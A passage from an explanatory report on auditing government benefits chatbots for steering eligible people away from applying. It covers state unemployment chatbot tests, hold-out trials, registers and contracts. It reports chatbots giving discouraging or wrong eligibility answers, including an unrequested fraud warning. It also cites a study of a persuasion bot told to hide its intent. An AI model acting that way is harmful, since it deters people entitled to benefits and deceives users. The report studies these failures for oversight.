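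Typing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus that a program could test. They used a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and instructions from the internet that supposedly came from Rufus, though they couldn't confirm this. The copy let them test 1,620 prompts, but it had no access to Amazon's product information, so they could check only how often its answers were unsure, not whether they were correct.

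The copy and the real Rufus were either both sure or both unsure on more than 90% of identical prompts. This may be weak evidence that the copy matches Rufus. If each were unsure at random 5% of the time, they would match on about 90% of prompts by chance, because both would usually be sure. An auditor should instead check how often the copy is unsure on the prompts where the real Rufus is unsure.

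A copy can also lack the live system's filters and databases, and it won't change when the supplier updates the original. It is better for finding questions that might cause trouble than for proving that they do. The auditor can then test those questions on the live chatbot.

### Twenty-five unemployment chatbots

Daw and colleagues cite a study by Ho and colleagues as an example of auditing benefits chatbots. It is the closest test to Denise's situation. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on state websites in 25 states and asked each one three questions about unemployment insurance. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did. Five of the chatbots appeared to use generative AI, which writes its own replies. Most of the others matched questions to prepared answers.

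| Question | Helpful answers (of 25) | Generative chatbots (of 5) | Other chatbots (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I file? | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| What documents do I need? | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Am I eligible if I quit because of health issues? | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Awards and official accuracy figures were a poor guide to a chatbot's performance. New York's chatbot had won an innovation award but couldn't answer any of the three questions. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot couldn't tell the auditors which documents they needed.

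Some replies could have discouraged people from applying. When asked about documents, New Jersey's chatbot replied that federal pandemic benefits had ended, which might lead someone to think that unemployment insurance had ended too. Many states pay unemployment benefits to people who had to leave a job for health reasons. When the auditors asked Colorado's chatbot about this, its reply included a warning that quitting just to get benefits is fraud and could lead to criminal penalties.

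The scoring was harsh in at least one case. Texas's chatbot connected the user to a live person at the first question. Ho and colleagues didn't count this among the 14 helpful answers, though it may have been the best response for someone who needs to file today.

The auditors then gave the five generative chatbots a longer test (the article mentions 11 questions, but its appendix lists ten). Indiana's and Mississippi's made one mistake each, while South Dakota's got only three answers right. To qualify in Florida, a person's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times their earnings in their best quarter. The auditors described someone with $7,000 in total and $3,000 in the best quarter, who needs only $4,500. Florida's chatbot stated the rule correctly but concluded that $7,000 wasn't enough. Mississippi's made the opposite kind of mistake, describing an earnings rule as easier to meet than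 it is.

The Mississippi mistake could lead someone to waste an afternoon on a hopeless application, while the Florida one could keep an eligible person from getting the benefit. An accuracy score counts them equally. An auditor should therefore record whether each mistake encourages or discourages applying, and check whether discouraging mistakes are more common for some users.

Ho and colleagues didn't vary who was asking, so their audit measures the general quality of the answers, not differences between groups. Their tables record one answer to each question, which is weak evidence about chatbots whose replies can vary. The results also go out of date quickly. Nevada had a chatbot when they ran a first version of the audit in August 2024, but it was gone by July 2025.

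### Compare the chatbot with the people it replaces

A chatbot that makes mistakes may still be better than the phone line. Ho and colleagues found no public figures on how accurate call centres for SNAP or unemployment insurance are. An agency can measure this, as the IRS does by reviewing a random sample of recorded calls. It reported that 91.4% of its answers about tax law were accurate in 2023. In 1987, government auditors found that its phone line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time.

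A comparison of a chatbot with staff has to account for the kinds of questions each receives. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of simple questions and 70% of complex ones correctly, while staff answer 93% and 65% correctly. If half of the chatbot's questions are complex but only a tenth of the staff's are, the chatbot's overall accuracy is 82.5% and the staff's is about 90%. The chatbot looks worse even though it does better on both kinds of question. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend sorting questions by type before comparing the totals.

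### Find out who the missing applicants were

Suppose a hold-out test finds that a chatbot lowered the share of people who completed an application from 70% to 65%, or 50 fewer per 1,000 people. Those 50 might have qualified, or the chatbot might have saved them from a pointless application.

The auditor needs to contact a random sample of people who left, from both the chatbot group and the hold-out group, and have a trained worker check whether they would have qualified on the day they asked. Asking people whether they thought they were eligible isn't enough. According to the survey that Ho and colleagues cite, most unemployed people who don't apply for unemployment insurance believe they aren't eligible, but some of them may be wrong. The table shows two possible results for every 1,000 people who contact the agency.

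| | Didn't apply | Eligible | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out group | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Chatbot that mostly prevents useless applications | 350 | 125 | 225 |
| Chatbot that mostly deters eligible people | 350 | 160 | 190 |

The first chatbot causes five eligible people to miss out on a benefit and spares 45 others some wasted effort. For the second chatbot, those numbers are 40 and ten. Without the hold-out group, an auditor might blame the second chatbot for all 160 eligible people who didn't apply, although 120 of them would have dropped out anyway.

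An auditor can get a cheaper first answer from the agency's own decisions. If the chatbot group has 40 fewer approvals per 1,000 people, the missing applicants were mostly eligible. Deshpande and Li used the same reasoning in their study of office closures. Following people up can also reveal why they left and identify eligible people whom the agency would have refused for a missed interview.

The main weakness is that many people won't reply. Suppose the auditor tries to contact 200 people who left, reaches 120 and finds that 48 of them (40%) were eligible. The true share of the 200 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 80 were eligible, to 64%, if all of them were. People with unstable housing or a disconnected phone are harder to reach and may be more likely to qualify. The auditor can narrow the range by trying several ways of contacting a small random subset of the 80.

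Any eligible people the auditor finds should get help applying. But their applications shouldn't count in the trial's results, because the chatbot didn't produce them.

### Missing demographic data

Agencies often learn an applicant's race, age or disability from the application form, which people who never apply don't fill in. An auditor who compares groups using only the details on file would therefore miss people who were steered away from applying.

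The agency could ask users for these details at the start, but the question might make people leave, especially if they fear how the agency will use the answer. It could ask only a random tenth of users and check whether they are less likely to apply than the rest. Asking at the end of the chat is less intrusive but misses anyone who closes the window early.

An auditor can also guess a person's group from their name or address, but wrong guesses can hide a gap. Suppose two groups of equal size complete applications at rates of 70% and 60%, and the guess is right 80% of the time. The group labelled A is then 80% A and 20% B, so its rate is 68%. The rate for the group labelled B is 62%, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten. If the guess is less accurate for the people who have the most trouble with the service, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

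Matched-pair tests avoid this problem because the tester chooses the profile. They show how a chatbot treats each profile, but not how many real people that treatment affects.

### Privacy and the limits of transcripts

To follow one person from a chat to a phone call to an application, an auditor must link records that the agency might otherwise keep apart. These records can be sensitive, because people tell benefits chatbots about illnesses, debts and immigration problems. The auditor can replace names with random codes, let a separate team hold the list that matches codes to names, and delete the links when the study ends. The auditor may also have to withhold results for very small groups, because a table showing one refusal in a village could identify someone.

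Contacting people who left can put them at risk. For example, a violent partner who reads someone's phone could see a message about an abandoned benefits claim. The agency should ask people in advance whether and how it may contact them, even though those who refuse will be missing from the results.

Transcripts are exact, easy to collect, and the best evidence of what a chatbot told people. But if a chat ends after one answer, an auditor can't tell from the transcript whether the user went on to file an application or gave up. Transcripts also omit people who opened the chat and left without typing.

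User ratings don't fill that gap, because people may give a wrong answer five stars if it is clear and friendly. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by the UK's Behavioural Insights Team in which people using a chatbot took slightly longer to find information, although the task felt easier.

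## What could oversight require, and at what cost?

An auditor can find steering only if the agency has kept the right records, the supplier shares them and someone is required to look. Listing front ends publicly and counting who drops out are fairly cheap, because the software already records most contacts. Guaranteeing everyone access to a human, or testing every new chatbot with a hold-out group, costs far more. It makes sense to apply the cheap duties everywhere and reserve the expensive ones for services that seem to be losing eligible people.

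### Which systems should the rules cover?

Agencies can avoid rules that depend on a system's role in a decision. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that an agency can remove a hiring tool from the high-impact category by finding that its output isn't a "principal basis" for a decision or action. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* warns that focusing on high-impact systems could make risky uses just below the threshold harder to see.

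The UK's public register of algorithms has a broader test. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), central government bodies must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or that "directly interact[s] with the general public". The policy's examples include a website chatbot that only points people to the right page.

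Another option is to apply strict rules to any system that is found to change who reaches a decision. Ho and colleagues make a similar proposal, that testing should get stricter as the potential harm grows, from spot checks for software that digitises documents to field experiments for software that decides claims. But a rule based only on measured effect would miss any agency that didn't measure. Regulators could instead require agencies to count who reaches a decision whenever a system has contact with the public, and use those counts to determine which agencies have to do more.

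Nearly everything influences outcomes, including office hours and the wording of a poster, so oversight needs a limit, and a contact test sets a workable one. The UK policy leaves out internal helpdesk chatbots, calendar tools and models that forecast demand. It still covers a lot of harmless software, which is tolerable only if the basic duties are light.

### What does a register show?

The UK register had 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Enforcement is fairly soft. Departments seeking approval for some technology spending must explain how they are meeting the requirement, but answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) proposes a legally enforceable duty and a link to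 the register wherever people encounter a tool. US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year, according to National Law Review.

Publishing information helps only if people can find and use it. Australia made AI transparency statements mandatory for many government bodies in February 2025. A year later, the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative.

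A register can also include the wrong questions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, uses a voice assistant to handle about a million calls a month. The assistant asks callers why they are ringing, then sends them to a website, an automated answer or a member of staff. In its register entry, *Conversational Platform*, DWP answers the questions about human review and appeals by stating that the tool "does not make any decisions" and that callers can ask for a person.

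The entry reports a "9% increase in deflection", meaning that more callers went to another channel, but not how many of them got what they needed there. It also reports 97% success in speech recognition. If that figure applies to whole calls, the assistant misunderstands about 30,000 calls a month. The register would be much more useful if entries also had to state how many people made contact, how many asked for a human, how many reached one, and how many completed what they came to do.

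### Counting completed cases

HMRC, the UK tax authority, reports that 909,000 users of its digital assistant moved to a human adviser in the 2024–25 tax year up to early March, 20% fewer than the year before. Use of the assistant grew by 18.8%, so the share of chats that moved to an adviser fell from about 25% to 17%. In the register entry, HMRC calls the decrease "a positive" because fewer users needed an adviser. That may be right, but the share would also fall if more people gave up.

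Ho and colleagues would ideally have agencies track how many people complete an application, how many succeed and how many appeal. An agency could replace its containment target with the share of people who finished what they came to do and, in a checked sample, received correct answers. Correctly telling someone that they don't qualify should count as a success. Otherwise, the chatbot would score higher by encouraging hopeless applications.

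The agency would also need a record of abandoned contacts, showing when each person left and what the system had last told them. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the chatbot already uses a code to group each signed-in user's conversations. To link that code to a later benefit application, the agency would have to justify the link and tell users about it.

Comparing groups requires more sensitive information. DWP says the data behind its phone assistant contain no sensitive attributes. This protects callers, but it also means the data can't show whether the assistant fails more often for people with a speech impairment. Agencies can find out without collecting everyone's details, by asking a random sample of users to volunteer them or by running matched-pair tests. Volunteers may differ from other users, so a small gap among them would be weak evidence.

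### Who answers for a shared chatbot?

Suppose a company builds Denise's chatbot, the state's technology department runs it and a county office decides applications. If the chatbot discourages her from applying, each can say something true in its own defense. The company can say that the department chose the settings, the department can say that the chatbot decided nothing, and the county can say that it never received an application.

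A court may not resolve this. Ho and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused nearly 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), a federal appeals court said the software's interim findings hadn't themselves deprived anyone of property, because the losses came months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. Denise would have a harder case, since no official took anything from her.

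The agency that runs the front end should be mainly responsible, because it can change the settings or switch the system off, but it can't do the job without evidence from the other two.

| Requirement | Supplier | Agency that runs the front end | Office that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope based on effect | Reports what the system does and any changes to it | Measures who drops out | Provides counts of decisions |
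| Public register | Describes the technology | Publishes the entry and keeps it current | States whether its staff see the system's output |
| Records of abandoned contacts | Logs where each contact ends | Keeps the logs and investigates losses | Matches contacts with applications |
| Completed and correct outcomes | Accepts payment terms that don't reward containment | Sets the target and checks answers | Reports approvals and procedural denials |
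| Human route | Builds the transfer and passes on the conversation | Provides staff and publishes waiting times | Gives those staff access to cases |
| Hold-out group at launch | Makes it possible to switch the system off for some users | Runs the test and publishes the result | Treats both groups alike and reports outcomes |

The agency has to secure this cooperation in the contract, because a supplier has little reason to hand over unflattering logs later. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) directs US federal agencies to keep access to whatever they need to operate and monitor a system. The memo doesn't bind states, so a state buying a SNAP chatbot would have to write its own terms. Ho and colleagues suggest small trial contracts before a large one, refunds if a tool performs much worse than it did in testing, and a share of the budget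 for evaluation.

For Denise's chatbot, the contract should include at least:

- complete logs in a format the agency can read, including chats that users abandoned, with access continuing after the contract ends
- the results of every test the supplier runs on the service, including the ones it fails
- notice before the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the rules for transferring people, and a right to return to the earlier version
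- permission for the agency and independent auditors to test the live system and publish what they find
- a price that doesn't rise when people give up

Suppliers may object that this exposes trade secrets. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). That limit does little to hinder an auditor looking for steering, because weights don't show who gave up. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* states that companies selling algorithmic tools to public bodies should be comfortable with openness, and that the invitation to bid should make this clear.

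### A human route when staff are scarce

Code for America recommends that benefits chatbots always offer a way to reach a person. Agencies can reply that they don't have enough staff. Ho and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment offices reached a live representative. HMRC's assistant, by contrast, is available all night.

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, 5% of users ask for a human, and each call takes ten minutes. The calls would take about 830 hours a month, or the work of six or seven people who each spend 130 hours on the phone. Many agencies could staff these calls, but an agency that already can't answer its calls could not.

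The person who answers also has to be able to help. When New York's WIC programme tried adding live chat to its virtual assistant, the state's chat staff had no access to case records and often had to send people to a local office. Code for America and the state decided to improve the chatbot instead.

If getting help from a person is as slow as using the failing bot, an agency can at least keep people from losing their benefits because of the delay. For example, a chatbot could let Denise file the minimum SNAP application at midnight, which could secure her filing date, and then book a call. If the agency didn't call in time, it wouldn't deny her application for a missed interview.

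### Testing before everyone gets the new service

Requiring a hold-out group at every launch would go further than Ho and colleagues propose. They want agencies to measure how well staff perform, try a chatbot on a small representative group and keep monitoring it, but they don't think randomised trials should often be compulsory. They worry that strict rules for AI alone would favour bad phone lines that nobody evaluates. They would let agencies run small pilots without a full review, provided users had a reliable fallback.

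Small agencies also have too few users for a compulsory trial to reveal much. A more practical minimum is to launch in stages and keep the old service running until the first results are in. An agency that closes its old phone line on launch day can't later give a hold-out group the old service, even if the figures are worrying.

### When AI agents send the requests

Members of the public use AI too, and agencies may respond by making their services harder to use. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other reputable sources linked AI to a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the cases, people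 used AI to write text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves.

The August 2026 paper can't show how common such surges are or how much of them AI caused. It included only cases that someone had already attributed to AI, and only 25 of them had figures for volume over time. Some of the extra requests probably come from people with good claims who previously couldn't manage the paperwork. In those cases, the surge partly reflects wider access because of AI.

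Governments had introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect agencies to be tempted by friction because they can add it quickly, whereas redesigning a service can take years. They warn that friction deters poorer people and those with weaker digital skills most.

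Friction may also deter the wrong applicants. Suppose 400 of 1,000 eligible applicants use capable AI agents, and the agency adds a long form to reduce the load. The agents fill it in easily, but 60 of the other 600 applicants give up, even though the agents caused the surge. Compulsory in-person appointments would stop the agents, but they could cost Denise a day's pay.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check which services are vulnerable before a surge and build digital identity systems into the most exposed ones. An identity check can enforce a limit on repeat applications and fill in details the government already holds, but it can also make applying harder for people without the right documents. Agencies should therefore monitor a new identity check or appointment rule as they would a new chatbot.

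### Can disclosure solve the problem?

Telling people what a chatbot is for would be much cheaper than providing staff. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that approach on 1,500 UK adults, each of whom chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy.

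A random third of participants saw no notice, another third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the label and the bot's instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 points with the label alone and 6.3 points with the label and instructions. The label probably made no real difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

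This is good evidence that revealing a chatbot's purpose can make people more sceptical, at least about political arguments. Participants who saw the instructions also viewed the campaign behind the bot less favourably. A notice that a benefits chatbot is "designed to reduce calls to staff" might similarly lead Denise to question a vague answer. But the same scepticism could make a chatbot less persuasive when it rightly encourages eligible people to apply.

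Disclosure can't help people who never get through. Knowing the phone system's purpose doesn't help a caller it cuts off, and a person who never finds the chatbot doesn't see the notice. Someone who reads the notice and distrusts the chatbot's answer still needs another way to apply. The experiment couldn't measure whether a notice makes people leave, because everyone had to complete two rounds of chat. Where steering is accidental, as with the chatbot that shows a link only to people who type "apply", there is no hidden purpose to disclose.

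### A rule in two stages

A proportionate rule could start with light monitoring of every front end, including phone lines with no AI. Each agency would publish a register entry, count completed and abandoned contacts, check a sample of answers and estimate the reach rate once a year. It would immediately fix known faults, such as a wrong answer about whether people with jobs can apply. If the reach rate fell by more than a set amount, the agency would have to run a full study, with a hold-out group or staged comparison and follow-up of people who left.

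Suppose 20,000 people are eligible for a benefit each year. In the year before the chatbot, 12,000 of them reached a decision, and the next year 11,000 did, so the reach rate fell from 60% to 55%. The chatbot may not be the cause, since a local employer might have started hiring. The agency would have to investigate the drop if the threshold were four points, but not if it were six.

Choosing between them means trading one kind of mistake for another. Suppose chance and survey error move the measured change in the reach rate by about two points (one standard deviation) in a typical year. The table shows the expected results for 50 harmless front ends and ten that each lower the reach rate by four points.

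| Fall that triggers a study | Harmless front ends studied | Harmful front ends missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 points | 1 of 50 | 5 of 10 |
| 6 points | 0 of 50 | 8 of 10 |

If each front end serves 20,000 eligible people a year, a four-point fall keeps 800 of them from getting a decision. Lowering the threshold from four points to two would require ten more studies and find three more harmful systems, which together affect 2,400 people a year. At an invented price of $200,000 each, the extra studies would cost about $830 per person affected. For comparison, the San Francisco households that lost SNAP benefits over a late interview went without an average of $558 each. But fixing a chatbot also protects people who apply in later years.

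Statisticians can produce the table, but choosing a row is a value judgement about how much public money to spend to stop eligible people from losing out. Whether to set the threshold as a percentage or a number of people is also a value judgement, because four percentage points means 800 people here and 80,000 in a programme with two million eligible people. Legislators or senior officials should make these choices publicly before launch, so that nobody can pick a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

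Groups need their own threshold. If the reach rate falls by 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of eligible people, the overall rate falls by only one point, which would not trigger a study. A stricter threshold for small groups would catch more of these losses but also produce more false alarms, because estimates for small groups are less precise. Officials must also decide whether a wider gap between groups should trigger a study when nobody is worse off, as may have happened with Virginia's portal.
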